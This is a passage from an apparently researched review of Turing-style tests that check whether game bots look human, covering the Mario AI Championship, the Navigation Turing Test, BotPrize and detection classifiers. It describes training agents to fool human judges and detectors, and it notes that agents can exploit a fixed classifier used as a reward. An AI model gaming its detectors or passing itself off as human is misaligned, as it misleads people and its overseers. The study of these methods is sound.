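Judges picked VLS in 34 of its 68 appearances, a rate of 0.5. The other rates were 0.6 for the novice, 0.45 for the expert, 0.2963 for TomAgent and 0.0923 for WSU-M-C. The five rates add up to 1.9386, and dividing 0.5 by that total gives 0.2579, the published VLS score of 25.79 percent. Because the five scores add up to 100 percent, each player would have scored 20 percent if all had seemed equally human.

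The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which the judge had no preference. It is calculated from figures Shaker and colleagues give for their statistical tests.

| Player | Appearances | Picks | Published score | Picks among clear preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice human | 45 | 27 | 30.95% | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| VLS | 68 | 34 | 25.79% | 34 of 56 (61%) |
| Expert human | 60 | 27 | 23.21% | 27 of 42 (64%) |
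| TomAgent | 54 | 16 | 15.28% | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| WSU-M-C | 65 | 6 | 4.76% | 6 of 48 (13%) |

Judges chose which of two players looked more human, and they picked VLS, the best bot, in half of its appearances. The other player was often another bot, so a judge could have picked VLS while being sure that both were programs. The organizers misread the published score in *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012*, which reports that the best bot convinced 26 percent of spectators that it was a human player.

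The formula has other weaknesses. It corrects for how often a player appeared but not for which opponents it faced, so a player often paired with WSU-M-C would have had an advantage. It also counts a tie as a failure for both players, which is the only reason VLS finished ahead of the expert. When judges had a preference, they picked the expert slightly more often.

### The expert who was hard to tell from a bot

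Shaker and colleagues compared each pair of players with a Mann-Whitney U test, which here amounts to comparing their shares of clear preferences. They called a difference significant only if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, was below 0.01. The expert differed significantly from WSU-M-C but not from VLS (p = 0.72) or TomAgent (p = 0.06).

The two failures have different causes. Judges favored the expert 64 percent of the time and VLS 61 percent, so there was hardly any difference to detect. TomAgent was 21 points behind the expert, but with only about 40 preferences for each player, the standard error of that gap is about 11 points. A gap needed to be about 29 points to be significant. A larger test might well have found a significant difference between the expert and TomAgent.

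The novice did better and differed significantly from TomAgent (p = 0.006) and WSU-M-C, but not from VLS (p = 0.16). Shaker and colleagues concluded that experts are more likely than beginners to be mistaken for bots, and that expert play is easier to imitate. But their test also showed no significant difference between the expert and the novice (p = 0.31).

A later and larger test found evidence against the idea that skilled players look like bots, though the idea is reasonable and the BotPrize judges of 2008 also suspected good players. In *Platformer Level Design for Player Believability*, Camilleri, Yannakakis and Dingli (2016) collected 1,605 comparisons from about 391 viewers, using a version of the game with a penguin in place of Mario. The viewers watched two humans, one clearly better than the other, along with Baumgarten's A* agent and a bot modeled on REALM. Most viewers correctly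 identified both humans. Viewers who rated themselves good or expert at *Super Mario Bros* distinguished people from bots better than novices did, and many novices mistook the REALM-like bot for a human.

### Standing still, turning back and ducking

To find out what made a player look human, Shaker and colleagues measured how players spent their time on a set of easy levels. The humans occasionally stood still, changed direction, collected items and killed enemies by stomping on them. The bot VLS also turned back to the left, collected the most coins of any bot and stomped on many enemies. WSU-M-C, the least convincing bot, mostly ran to the right and kept ducking, although nothing in those levels required it.

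The analysis behind these cues used logs from only the easiest kind of level, although the judges had also seen harder ones, and it didn't connect particular votes with particular behavior. With only five players to compare, many habits will match the ranking by chance. Shaker and colleagues also write that humans "stand still and think now and then" while bots don't, but the logs can't show whether a player who stood still was thinking. TomAgent had pauses built in and still came fourth.

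Spectators' own comments are more informative. In the 2012 test, they named hesitation and broken-off actions as especially human. *Imitating human playing styles in Super Mario Bros* (Ortega, Shaker and colleagues, 2012) reports similar comments from a separate test, in which 67 people each watched six pairs of videos and had to say which player was human. They picked the real human in 110 of 134 appearances (82 percent). They mentioned pauses after risky moves, hesitation at dangerous places and small slips, such as ducking for half a second after pressing the wrong button.

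Ducking for no reason made one player look human and another look like a bot. A single short duck looks like a slip of the finger, but a player who ducks all the time doesn't seem to know what ducking is for. A log of only total ducking time wouldn't show this difference. Even an obvious blunder can be ambiguous. One viewer pointed out that a player walking into a wall might be a three-year-old rather than a bot.

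Camilleri and colleagues checked such cues against viewers' votes. In about 62 percent of the pairs where viewers had a clear preference, they judged the player that spent more time running left to be more human. Kicking enemy shells and being killed by enemies were also associated with looking human. Viewers, especially experienced ones, found players more human in levels with wider gaps. Camilleri and colleagues suggest that a wide gap shows more of a player's behavior. If they are right, level design can partly make up for a spectator's inability to probe the player.

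Togelius and colleagues had anticipated this with an example from the economist Herbert Simon. An ant on a beach follows a complicated path, but the complexity may come from the beach rather than the ant. Similarly, a simple bot may look thoughtful because its level forces it to stop and turn around.

Researchers can also measure resemblance to humans without spectators. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, count how often a bot's most likely action matches what a recorded human did in the same situation. Bots trained only on game rewards matched 1.5 percent of the time, and further training on human recordings raised this to 32.4 percent. This measure avoids judges' prejudices, but it penalizes a bot for any reasonable action that the recorded human didn't take. It may also be a poor guide to what spectators will believe. Ortega and colleagues tested one bot that had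 learned to reproduce human button presses situation by situation, and viewers found it the least human of all, probably because it made mistakes like running in place against a wall. Arimura and colleagues make no claims about strategy, intent or how the play looks to people.

### What two human players can establish

The 2010 test had one human player and the 2012 test had two. Adding judges makes those players' scores more precise, but it doesn't measure how much other people's scores would differ. In the 2010 BotPrize, one human scored more than twice as high as another, so a single person can represent human players very poorly.

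This matters most for the claim about experts, because the 2012 test had only one expert and one novice, however many judges watched them. The two differed in skill, but presumably also in patience, in their interest in coins and in how often they pressed the wrong button. Any of these could have affected the votes. Separating skill from personal habit would take many experts and many novices playing the same levels.

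## The Navigation Turing Test and agents trained to look human

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021), Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues from Microsoft Research and the game studio Ninja Theory made players easier to compare by limiting the believability test to a single activity, getting from one place to another. Judges had only the way a character moved to go by, and they easily spotted the 2021 agents. Two years later, a group including some of the same researchers trained an agent to avoid the earlier agents' most conspicuous habits, and judges could not tell it from a person.

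### Running to the blue containers

The test used a team combat game with a map about 500 by 320 meters, in a version where players could only move. Each run began on an island off the main map. The character had to jump across and run to a group of light blue containers, which the game placed at random in one of 16 locations. Seven people who knew the game and the map well recorded 140 runs, and the judges saw clips from three of these players.

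The two agents had learned the task by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favor those that earn a higher numerical reward. Both earned reward for getting closer to the containers and 1 point for arriving. They lost 1 point for dying, which could happen if they fell off the map, and 0.01 at every step, so taking longer reduced their total reward. Neither was rewarded for looking human. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as its own position and the direction and distance of the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse 32-by-32-pixel image showing how far away things were. Devlin and colleagues expected the image to make it more humanlike, since people also steer by sight.

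Sixty Microsoft employees served as judges, 30 for each agent. Each judge watched ten pairs of videos side by side and said which video in each pair was more likely to show a human. Six pairs showed a person and an agent, and the other four showed the two agents. The human players had stood still while they ended the recording, so the researchers cut the last one to three seconds from their videos. Otherwise, judges could have identified the humans by a pause unrelated to navigation.

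Judges identified the person in 84 percent of the pairs with the hybrid agent and 77 percent of those with the symbolic agent, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Yet most judges who saw the two agents together found the hybrid more humanlike. If likeness to humans were a single scale, the hybrid should have been harder to tell from a person, but it was slightly easier. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.046), so it may be due to chance or to the particular clips.

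Context also affected the verdicts. In the agent-against-agent pairs, judges preferred the hybrid 78 percent of the time in the first study, where it appeared in all ten pairs, and 62 percent in the second, where the symbolic agent appeared in all ten. Each agent therefore did better with the group that had seen more of it. Devlin and colleagues mention exposure as a possible explanation.

Both agents clearly failed, but the researchers hadn't said what would count as passing.

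### The agent that passed

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) set a pass mark in *Navigates Like Me*. An agent passes if judges' accuracy doesn't differ significantly from chance. They calculated each judge's accuracy over six pairs and took the median. They then resampled the judges 10,000 times (bootstrapping) to estimate how much the median might vary. The agent passed if the 95 percent interval included 50 percent.

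They also built a new agent to correct three habits they had noticed in recordings of the old ones: swinging the camera wildly and turning suddenly, often hitting walls, and moving more slowly than expected. They kept the hybrid agent's design but subtracted reward for each habit, for example 0.05 for hitting a wall. They also gave the agent six turning angles on each side instead of three, so it could turn more gradually. They named the agent after reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to a reward to encourage certain behavior. By the end of training, all three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the target, so a difference in skill can't explain the verdicts.

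The judges, recruited through Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, also rated their own uncertainty from 1 (extremely certain) to 5 (extremely uncertain).

| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% interval | Median uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% | 67–100% | 2.17 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% | 83–100% | 1.92 |
| Reward-shaping | 92 | 50% | 50–50% | 2.17 |

The reward-shaping agent passed, with an interval of zero width. That width overstates the precision of the result, because a judge who sees six pairs can score only 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 100 percent, and the median jumps between those values. Even if every judge had a 57 percent chance of being right about each pair, we would expect the median score to be three out of six. The test could therefore miss a modest ability to spot the agent.

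A rule like this also favors small studies. An agent passes when the study finds no difference, and a study with few judges will miss most differences. Milani and colleagues partly guarded against this. They used nearly twice as many judges for the new agent, and when they repeatedly drew 50 of those judges at random, the agent passed every time.

The choice of clips is a bigger worry, as the choice of human players was in the Mario tests. All the judges in a study saw the same six pairs, and a different six might have included a collision that made the agent look less human. The human clips also differed between studies, because the researchers matched them to the agents' destinations. Still, a fall from 83 to 50 percent is large, and the most likely explanation is that the penalties worked.

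Judges did no better than chance with the new agent, yet they were nearly "somewhat certain" of their answers (a score of 2 on the uncertainty scale). They were exactly as sure as the judges of the symbolic agent, who were usually right. Milani and colleagues conclude that judges showed less false confidence with the new agent than with the hybrid. This seems backwards, since only the judges of the hybrid had good reason to be confident.

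### Which question were the judges answering?

In 2021, Devlin and colleagues asked which video was more likely to be human. Milani and colleagues later asked which one "navigates more like a human would in the real world", because they wanted convincing characters and did not want to deceive players about who was in control. The new wording moved the test from player believability toward character believability, but the scoring still depended on who had controlled the character.

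A character controlled by a person may not move the way a person walks. Someone using a keyboard and mouse may clip a wall or turn in jerks, as no pedestrian would. If the agent moved more smoothly, a judge who chose it would have answered the question sensibly but been marked wrong.

The judges' written reasons show that they interpreted the question differently. One objected that a real person couldn't jump down so far "without severely hurting themselves". Another thought a brief bump into a wall seemed human, as if the player had looked away. In a sample of 53 reasons, 11 were clearly about people playing games, 2 were clearly about people in real life, and 40 could have been about either.

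The paired format has since spread to other games. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a study in which people watch 30 game segments, some with an agent built on a language model, and say which player is the AI. The study leaves out the openings, where players mostly follow memorized theory and reveal little of their own style.

### Smoothness as a sign of a human, and of a machine

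In *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation*, Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022) examined the reasons behind hundreds of crowd-sourced judgments. They concentrated on an agent that had passed the test, almost certainly the reward-shaping agent. Milani and colleagues published a fuller analysis in 2023, sorting 395 written reasons from the hybrid and reward-shaping studies into six categories. Two people sorted the reasons and agreed well on the quarter that both of them categorized.

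Judges most often mentioned how smoothly the character moved, how purposeful it seemed and how it responded to its surroundings, for example by staying on a path or picking up useful items. Less often, they cited collision avoidance, gut feeling or a comparison with their own play. They usually took the smoother, more purposeful and more responsive player for the human. They gave much the same reasons whichever agent they were watching, but with the reward-shaping agent those reasons no longer led them to the right answer.

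The researchers separated judges who got at least five of six pairs right from the rest, to see which reasons went with correct answers. Both groups mentioned smoothness equally often, in about 40 percent of their reasons for calling a player humanlike and 49 percent of those for calling one not humanlike. But the accurate judges more often took smooth movement as a sign of a human, while the less accurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine. The less accurate judges apparently expected an AI to move perfectly, as BotPrize judges had expected bots to aim perfectly.

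The less accurate judges also wrote more about how the player responded to its surroundings. One judged wrongly after reasoning that a human would generally "take the easiest route". The more accurate judges cited gut feeling and comparisons with their own play about as often as the less accurate ones did. Experience with games made no difference to accuracy, whereas experienced players were the better judges in the platform game tested by Camilleri and colleagues. Milani and colleagues suggest that gamers have no advantage at judging movement because everyone has watched people walk and run.

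The accurate judges may have had the easier agent to judge, rather than a better idea of how humans move. The comparison combines two studies, and in the hybrid study the agent was jerky, which made smoothness a reliable sign of the person. At least half of the hybrid agent's judges got five or six pairs right, while someone guessing would do that about one time in nine. The accurate group must therefore have come largely from that study. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that looking for the jerkier player only helps if nobody has designed the AI to be less jerky than a person.

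### Replacing the judge with a classifier

An agent changes constantly during training, and asking people to judge every version would cost too much. The main purpose of the 2021 work was to automate the judge. In *Automatable Evaluation Method Oriented Toward Behaviour Believability for Video Games* (2010), Tencé and Buche had already wanted a test that could run overnight without any people.

Tencé and Buche recorded six people and eight bots in *Unreal Tournament 2004* for 20 minutes each. Every eighth of a second, they measured how sharply a character had changed direction and how its movement compared with where it was aiming. For each measurement, they summarized each player's habits as a list of 20 numbers. One standard way of comparing the lists separated all the humans from all the bots with a straight line. Another, which treats slightly different angles as nearly the same, mixed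 humans and bots together. Tencé and Buche thought the bots might move like people overall but lack the small irregularities of steering with a keyboard. The right comparison depends on what people notice, and they hadn't asked any judges.

Devlin and colleagues did have judges to compare their classifiers with. They trained six of these programs, which learn from labeled examples how to sort new ones. Some received only the character's position at each moment, others received the game video, one received a drawing of the route from above, and the last received a "bar code" made by squashing each video frame into a single line and stacking the lines. Some classifiers processed each moment separately, while others also used the order of events.

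The labels didn't come from judges, because human verdicts were too scarce to train on. Instead, every run by a person counted as human and every run by an agent as not human. For each example, training tried to reduce the quantity

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 for a person and 0 for an agent, and *p* is the probability that the classifier assigns to "human". If a classifier gives an agent's run a 60 percent chance of being human, the loss is 0.9. At 99 percent it is 4.6, so confident mistakes cost far more. The researchers hoped that a program trained to recognize who had produced a run would also learn what people find humanlike.

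On new runs, the two classifiers that received only positions did best, at 85 percent correct. The one given an overhead view of the route got 58 percent. The success of the position-only classifiers surprised the researchers, since judges watch video and never see coordinates. They think the video classifiers had probably learned details of the training clips that didn't carry over to new runs.

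Every classifier did poorly at predicting which of two agents people would judge more human. These pairs test whether a classifier's judgments match people's, because neither player is human and the only thing to predict is which one people think looks more human. Pairs of a person and an agent can't test this, because the majority of judges always identified the person, so any classifier that was right automatically agreed with them. The poor results on pairs of agents are a serious failing in a tool meant to guide training, where a designer mostly needs to know which of two imperfect versions looks more human.

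Devlin and colleagues advise against using the classifiers directly as a reward, because agents can learn to exploit a fixed classifier. For example, if a classifier receives only positions, an agent could swing its camera around wildly without lowering its reward, though a human judge would notice at once. Devlin and colleagues also suggest that a classifier might make finer distinctions if it could question the agent, as Turing's interrogator could.

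### A classifier for a tactical war game

Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a classifier on *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, a game in which two players take turns moving up to four soldiers each. The classifier received the last 250 states of a match in two forms. One was a stack of six maps showing features such as obstacles and each soldier's health. The other was a set of running totals for both players, including damage dealt, grenades used and damage to their own side.

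Their headline result is an F1 score of 0.92, up from 0.58 for an earlier model that used 20 summary figures per match. The comparison isn't quite fair, since they had tested the earlier model on a separate and much smaller set of matches. An F1 score combines precision, the share of players labeled human who really were human, with recall, the share of real humans that the classifier found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

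The classifier's recall for humans was 0.81, so it misclassified nearly one human in five as a bot. Its precision for humans was 0.87, which gives an F1 score of 0.84. The published 0.92 averages the F1 scores for humans and bots, so the score for bots must have been close to 1. Bots were easy to recognize partly because they were so common. Both players were bots in 96 percent of the 93,195 matches.

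The classifier also learned from only one kind of bot. That bot would shoot its own soldiers, which people rarely do, so this habit might have helped identify it. In one match it had two soldiers left against one, and the soldier with the best shot had a teammate in the way. It fired anyway, killed both the teammate and the enemy, and won. If the classifier had learned to look for such behavior, it would be less useful against a bot with different habits.

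Świechowski and Ślęzak checked the classifier's answers against who had actually been playing, without using human judges. They propose using the classifier for quality control by improving the bots until they fool it, then retraining it and repeating the process. *CogniPlay* (2025), which discusses a similarity test from the makers of the humanlike chess engine Maia, cautions that such a test isn't a standalone measure of human-likeness. Language models that process video could take over some of the judging. In *PlaySuite* (2026), one such model rated players' progress in a game almost as consistently as people did, though rating progress is different from judging human-likeness.

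### Building an agent from human movements

Penalties require designers to know which habits look wrong. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by limiting an agent to sequences of actions derived from human recordings. The agent controlled a simulated robot hand rather than a video game character. It had to open a door, hammer in a nail, turn a pen to a given angle or move a ball, and each task had 25 recordings of people succeeding.

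The method, macro action quantization or MAQ, has two stages. First, it cuts the human recordings into overlapping stretches of, in the best agent, nine consecutive actions. A neural network learns to compress each stretch into one of 16 codes and to rebuild the actions from the code and the current situation. Then a reinforcement learning agent practices the task, but it can choose only among the 16 codes. The network turns the chosen code into nine actions, the hand carries out all nine, and the agent chooses again. In symbols, the agent looks for

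*m*\* = argmax E[*R*(*s*, *m*)], with *m* limited to *H*

where *s* is the situation, *m* a stretch of actions, *R* the reward it earns and *H* the set of humanlike stretches. Without the limit to *H*, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

Guo and colleagues added MAQ to three existing learning methods. SAC learns only by trial and error, while IQL and RLPD also use recorded data. For comparison, they trained one agent just to copy the recordings. Nineteen people then judged videos in two tests. In the first, they picked the human from a pair of one person and one agent. In the second, they picked the more humanlike player from a pair that could also be two agents. The table shows averages over the four tasks.

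| Player | Task success | Chosen over a human | Share of pairs won in the ranking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | – | 74% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 52% | 39% | 71% |
| SAC with MAQ | 28% | 34% | 61% |
| IQL with MAQ | 39% | 32% | 61% |
| Copying only | 11% | 24% | 43% |
| RLPD | 68% | 24% | 38% |
| IQL | 14% | 13% | 38% |
| SAC | 19% | 19% | 14% |

When judges had to choose between the best agent and a person, they picked the person 61 percent of the time. With 19 judges and four tasks, that figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the agent may be closer to passing or further from it than this result indicates. Guo and colleagues say that the agent can convincingly fool people, and its ranking score of 71 percent is close to the human score of 74 percent. But much of the agent's score came from beating other agents, the same weakness as in the Mario scores of 2012.

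The contrast with SAC's 14 percent also overstates MAQ's effect, because SAC used no human data. RLPD alone is a better comparison for the best agent. Adding MAQ to RLPD raised its ranking score from 38 to 71 percent, still a large gain, but lowered its task success from 68 to 52 percent.

Guo and colleagues also measured human likeness without judges, by comparing movements with three human recordings per task that they had kept out of training. A score of 1 means the movements were as close to the human recordings as those recordings were to one another, and 0 means they were no closer than random movement. In the door task, SAC scored −0.39 on one version of this measure, so its hand moved less like a person's than a randomly moving hand did. MAQ raised the score to 0.80. They warn that the measure "does not capture the full semantics or intent of human-like behavior".

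### When likeness becomes the target

A cue is useful to a judge only as long as bots and people differ on it. In 2021, jerky turns were good evidence of an agent. Once Milani and colleagues had made jerky turns expensive, judges who relied on them were left guessing. The cycle proposed by Świechowski and Ślęzak would repeat this indefinitely, with each round of improvement removing whatever cues the classifier had found and each round of retraining looking for new ones. A bot that had been through many rounds might differ from people only in ways that no human judge would notice. (Training on human approval carries a similar risk.)

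Training an agent to look human can also make it worse at its task. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a Turing test discourages a machine from being inhumanly smart. In the hammer task, plain RLPD always succeeded by driving the nail in with one hard blow, but judges found this unlike a human. With MAQ, the agent tapped the nail several times and looked much more human, but succeeded only 56 percent of the time.

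In these experiments, a better likeness score could hardly show what the agent was trying to do, because the designers changed how the agents behaved but kept the original goal. The reward-shaping agent still earned its points by running to the blue containers, and the MAQ agents still maximized the same *R*. Someone could attach the same penalties for jerky turns and collisions to a reward for running somewhere else. Judges in this test would notice, since the containers are in plain view, but on a map without a marked target the agent would look just as human as before.

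The judges also tended to describe the player they thought less human as less goal-directed. Yet the hybrid agent, which they usually identified correctly, had been rewarded in training only for reaching the containers quickly and alive, and it reliably reached them. It was probably more single-minded than most human players, so the judges were reading a lack of purpose into the way it moved.

In the hammer task, IQL with MAQ never finished within the time limit, but four of the 19 judges ranked it the most humanlike player, only one fewer than chose the human recording. The agents had 200 steps, while the people in the recordings had needed 451 on average, so a person working at that pace would have failed too. When Guo and colleagues allowed 450 steps, the success rate of RLPD with MAQ rose from 56 to 72 percent. The judges may well have been right that the slower IQL agent hammered like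 a person, but their rankings didn't measure how well it hammered.

In the pen task, people ranked IQL with MAQ first six times and the human recording only twice, although the agent succeeded in 42 percent of its attempts and the human recordings showed only successes. One judge complained that another agent "shows no intention of aiming or aligning". The judge could not establish this from the finger movements alone, since every agent except the pure copier had trained on a reward for getting the pen into position.

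Training an agent to look human does restrict the means it can use. The agent trained with plain RLPD opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand, and one judge thought the hand was passing through the handle. An agent limited to human movements is less likely to press the handle that way, and Guo and colleagues argue that more natural movement would make robots safer to work beside. The bot that shot its own soldier could likewise learn not to, but its goal would still be to win.

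## How the design of a test changes its verdict

A bot's humanness score depends on the test as well as on the bot. In the 2014 BotPrize, the same bots scored far higher with online spectators than with the people playing against them. *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games*, by Even and colleagues, lists seven features that differ from test to test: the game, whether judges play or watch, how long they have, how many judges there are, how experienced they are, what the organizers tell them, and what kind of answer they give. In the tests the paper reviews, judges saw anything from a 20-second clip to a 15-minute match, and panels ranged from 3 to 73 judges.

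Even and colleagues conclude that nobody can compare results obtained in such different ways. That is true of the raw scores, but if a test includes human players and reports how often judges called them human, readers can use that rate to correct for some of the differences.

### Sensitivity and response bias

The calculation comes from signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception. It assumes that each player gives the judge an impression of humanness that varies between encounters. People give a stronger impression of humanness than bots on average, but the two ranges overlap. The judge answers "human" whenever the impression exceeds some cutoff. A bot's score depends on how far apart the two averages are and where the judge sets the cutoff.

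Let H be the share of humans that judges call human, and F the share of bots that they call human. Sensitivity, or how well judges separate the two groups, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and response bias, their general leaning toward one answer, is

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. If judges call humans and bots human equally often, d′ is 0. Judges lean toward "bot" when c is positive and toward "human" when it is negative.

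An early test shows why the distinction matters. In 2000, Laird and Duchi, in *Creating Human-like Synthetic Characters with Multiple Skill Levels*, described a bot for the shooter *Quake* with four adjustable settings: decision time, aggressiveness, number of tactics and aiming skill. According to Hingston, they recorded games from the bot's point of view and did the same for five human players of differing skill. Eight judges took part, and three of them watched each tape. They recognized the humans in 16 of 18 verdicts but the bots in only 27 of 48, so they called bots human 21 times. That gives

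d′ = z(16/18) − z(21/48) = 1.22 + 0.16 = 1.38

and c = −(1.22 − 0.16)/2 = −0.53.

The *Quake* judges were more willing than the judges in the first BotPrize to call any player human. They called bots human 44 percent of the time and humans human 89 percent of the time, compared with 20 and 68 percent in the BotPrize. The BotPrize figures give a d′ of 1.3, close to the *Quake* value, so the two panels separated people from bots about equally well.

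Neither figure is precise. With 66 verdicts, the *Quake* judges' true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.2, and that range leaves out the added uncertainty from having the same few people give all the verdicts.

Laird and Duchi also tested which settings made the bot look human. Decision time and aim mattered, while aggressiveness and the number of tactics did not, though Hingston calls these findings only indicative because the data varied so much. The camera may have contributed to these results, because a judge looking through a player's eyes sees every small movement of the aim but may not see enough in a three-minute tape to count the player's tactics. Even and colleagues think a camera that follows the character from outside is promising but needs testing.

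### The BotPrize scores recalculated

The table applies the same formulas to the average scores from the BotPrize.

| Test | Humans called human | Bots called human | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quake*, 2000 | 89% | 44% | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| BotPrize 2008 | 68% | 20% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| BotPrize 2010 | 50% | 22% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| BotPrize 2012 | 41% | 34% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| BotPrize 2014, in the game | 17% | 13% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
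| BotPrize 2014, on video | 68% | 64% | 0.1 | −0.4 |

Between 2008 and 2012 the judges lost most of their sensitivity, while their leaning toward "bot", measured by c, hardly changed. The humans' scores could still fall steeply, since c is measured from the midpoint between the average human and the average bot, and better bots raise that midpoint. To stay balanced, a judge who faces better bots has to demand more before answering "human", and will then reject more people.

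A low d′ doesn't show why judges failed. The bots may have been convincing, the humans may have played oddly, or the format may have given judges too little information. Sensitivity also varies with the bot, even for the same judges. When 60 spectators in Hong Kong voted on *Super Mario* players, their d′ was 0.9 for the human against the A* agent but 0.2 for the same human against REALM, if undecided votes count as "not human".

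Measuring the effect of the judges' position requires keeping the players the same, as the 2014 BotPrize did. Polceanu and colleagues calculated that spectators found the players 5.2 times as humanlike as in-game judges did, and took this as evidence that humanness depends on context. The recalculated figures suggest a simpler explanation, that the two groups differed mostly in which answer they favored. In-game judges leaned strongly toward "bot" and spectators moderately toward "human", while sensitivity was close to zero in both groups.

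This result is only indicative, because the in-game scores may not be plain shares of votes. The video scores are plain shares. For example, Xenija's 82.4 percent is 14 votes out of 17, and MirrorBot's 73.3 percent is 11 out of 15. The in-game scores don't match any simple fraction. Mora and colleagues give the formula that combined the two scores but don't explain how the organizers calculated the in-game score. Jiménez, Mora and Fernández-Leiva mention in *Evolutionary Interactive Bot for the FPS Unreal Tournament 2004* that the contest also rated how reliably each player detected bots. One guess is that the organizers gave reliable judges more weight.

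The uncertainty affects the bias more than it affects the sensitivity. If the organizers' method had shrunk every in-game score to a third of the real share of votes, the real shares would be 50 percent for humans and 38 percent for bots. Sensitivity would then rise only to 0.3, but the bias would drop from 1.1 to 0.15, and most of the contrast with the spectators would disappear.

Judges who lean toward one answer aren't necessarily making a mistake, either. Six of the ten players in 2014 were bots, so calling everyone a bot would have beaten random guessing, as in the Hong Kong vote. What organizers tell judges about the mix of players can therefore change the scores without changing how well the judges can tell bots from humans.

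### Yes or no, a grade, or a choice of two

Asking judges to pick the human from a pair removes the leaning toward "human" or "bot", since every answer contains one of each. If P is the share of pairs that judges get right, the corresponding sensitivity is

d′ = √2 × z(P)

assuming that they don't favor the left or the right video. This puts the paired tests on the same scale as the others. In the first Navigation Turing Test, 84 percent correct for the hybrid agent works out at 1.4, about the same as for the *Quake* bot two decades earlier. For the best of the agents that Guo and colleagues built from human hand movements, 61 percent correct gives 0.4.

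Hingston decided against a forced choice because it compels judges to "toss a coin" when they cannot tell. This objection is weak because the coin tosses roughly cancel out over many verdicts, and a judge who feels unsure may still have a faint impression that is right more often than not. Even and colleagues left out a "don't know" option, citing research on questionnaires in which people used it to avoid the effort of deciding. Their judges had to answer "human" or "computer program" and then rate their certainty on a ten-step scale, but the certainty ratings did not change the bots' ranking in that contest.

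Rankings and yes-or-no verdicts also measure different things, since a judge can rank one player above another, as in the 2012 Mario test, while thinking both are bots. In *Studying Believability Assessment in Racing Games*, Pacheco, Tokarchuk and Perez-Liebana (2018) compared the two kinds of answer using recordings from two games. The results changed with how they asked, and they concluded that believability depends on the genre, the game and even the design of the questionnaire.

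Some researchers have tried to avoid an overall verdict. One checklist for shooter bots, described by Even and colleagues, has 48 cognitive skills in ten levels. Judges from the 2010 BotPrize found it appropriate but had trouble keeping its finer points in mind while judging. In another study, on a capture-the-flag game, the researchers assumed that a believable bot would have a middling score and play long matches. The bot they found most believable had played the longest match, as they expected, but had the lowest score.

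### How long to watch, and when to ask

Short clips can make a bot seem more believable than it is. While preparing their contest, Even and colleagues noticed that some bots looked credible for about three minutes and then began to repeat themselves, running back and forth or always attacking in the same way. A judge who sees 20 seconds of play has almost no chance of noticing this repetition. The researchers therefore wanted matches longer than three minutes and set a limit of five.

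A match's length in minutes is an imperfect measure of how much a judge has seen, because two players on a large map may spend most of the match looking for each other. Even and colleagues therefore also ended each match after ten kills in total. They decided against the usual rule, under which the first player to reach a set number of kills wins, because a close match could then contain nearly twice as many kills as a one-sided one.

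A single verdict at the end doesn't show what persuaded the judge. In *Discrete versus Ordinal Time-Continuous Believability Assessment*, Pacheco, Melhart and colleagues asked people to judge moment by moment instead. Participants played two one-minute rounds of *Mazing*, a game in which a computer-controlled opponent chases the player through a maze. The opponent had a setting called frustration, which differed between the two rounds. Higher frustration narrowed the opponent's field of view, sharpened its hearing and made its movements more erratic.

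After each round, participants watched a replay and judged whether the opponent was playing as a human would in that situation. One group marked each moment as believable or not, while the other moved a line up or down without limit. At the end, everyone said which of the two opponents had been more believable, or said that both were believable or neither was.

Pacheco and colleagues divided the replays into three-second stretches and counted those that each participant had rated above their own average for the round. The difference between the two rounds' counts correlated strongly with the final choice in the yes-or-no group (r = 0.74) but hardly at all in the other group (r = −0.11). The researchers concluded that yes-or-no marking works better for judging believability, perhaps because people find the question easier to understand.

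That may be right, but the analysis put the line at a disadvantage. Before counting, Pacheco and colleagues rescaled each line to run from 0 to 1 within its own video. Someone who found the first opponent fairly human throughout and the second fairly mechanical throughout could end up with two similar lines, without the difference that should have predicted the final choice. Pacheco and colleagues suspect that the extra processing favored the yes-or-no method. The groups were also small. Of the 89 people who tried the game, 27 remained after dropouts and the removal of unusual responses, with 16 in the yes-or-no group and 11 in the other.

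They also treated the final choice as correct and checked the running marks against it. But participants made that choice several minutes after judging the first opponent, and they tended to favor the second opponent. Where the marks and the final choice disagree, the marks may be the better record. Both opponents were programs, so the experiment couldn't test whether judging moment by moment helps people tell humans from bots.

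The running marks may be more useful to designers, who can see which behavior people objected to. Pacheco's thesis, *Believability Assessment and Modelling in Video Games*, describes training a model on such marks to predict believability from what is happening in the game. An agent guided by the model seemed more believable than one without it.

### Whose verdicts should count for more?

If some judges are better than others, a test could give the better judges' verdicts more weight. Gorman and colleagues did something like this in 2006 with bots that had learned to move around *Quake II* by imitating people. As Hingston describes it, viewers watched clips, reported how experienced they were with games, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely each player was to be human. The researchers combined the ratings and experience levels into a weighted average called the believability index.

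In general, a weighted average multiplies each rating r by a weight w and divides by the total weight:

index = Σ(*w* × *r*) / Σ*w*

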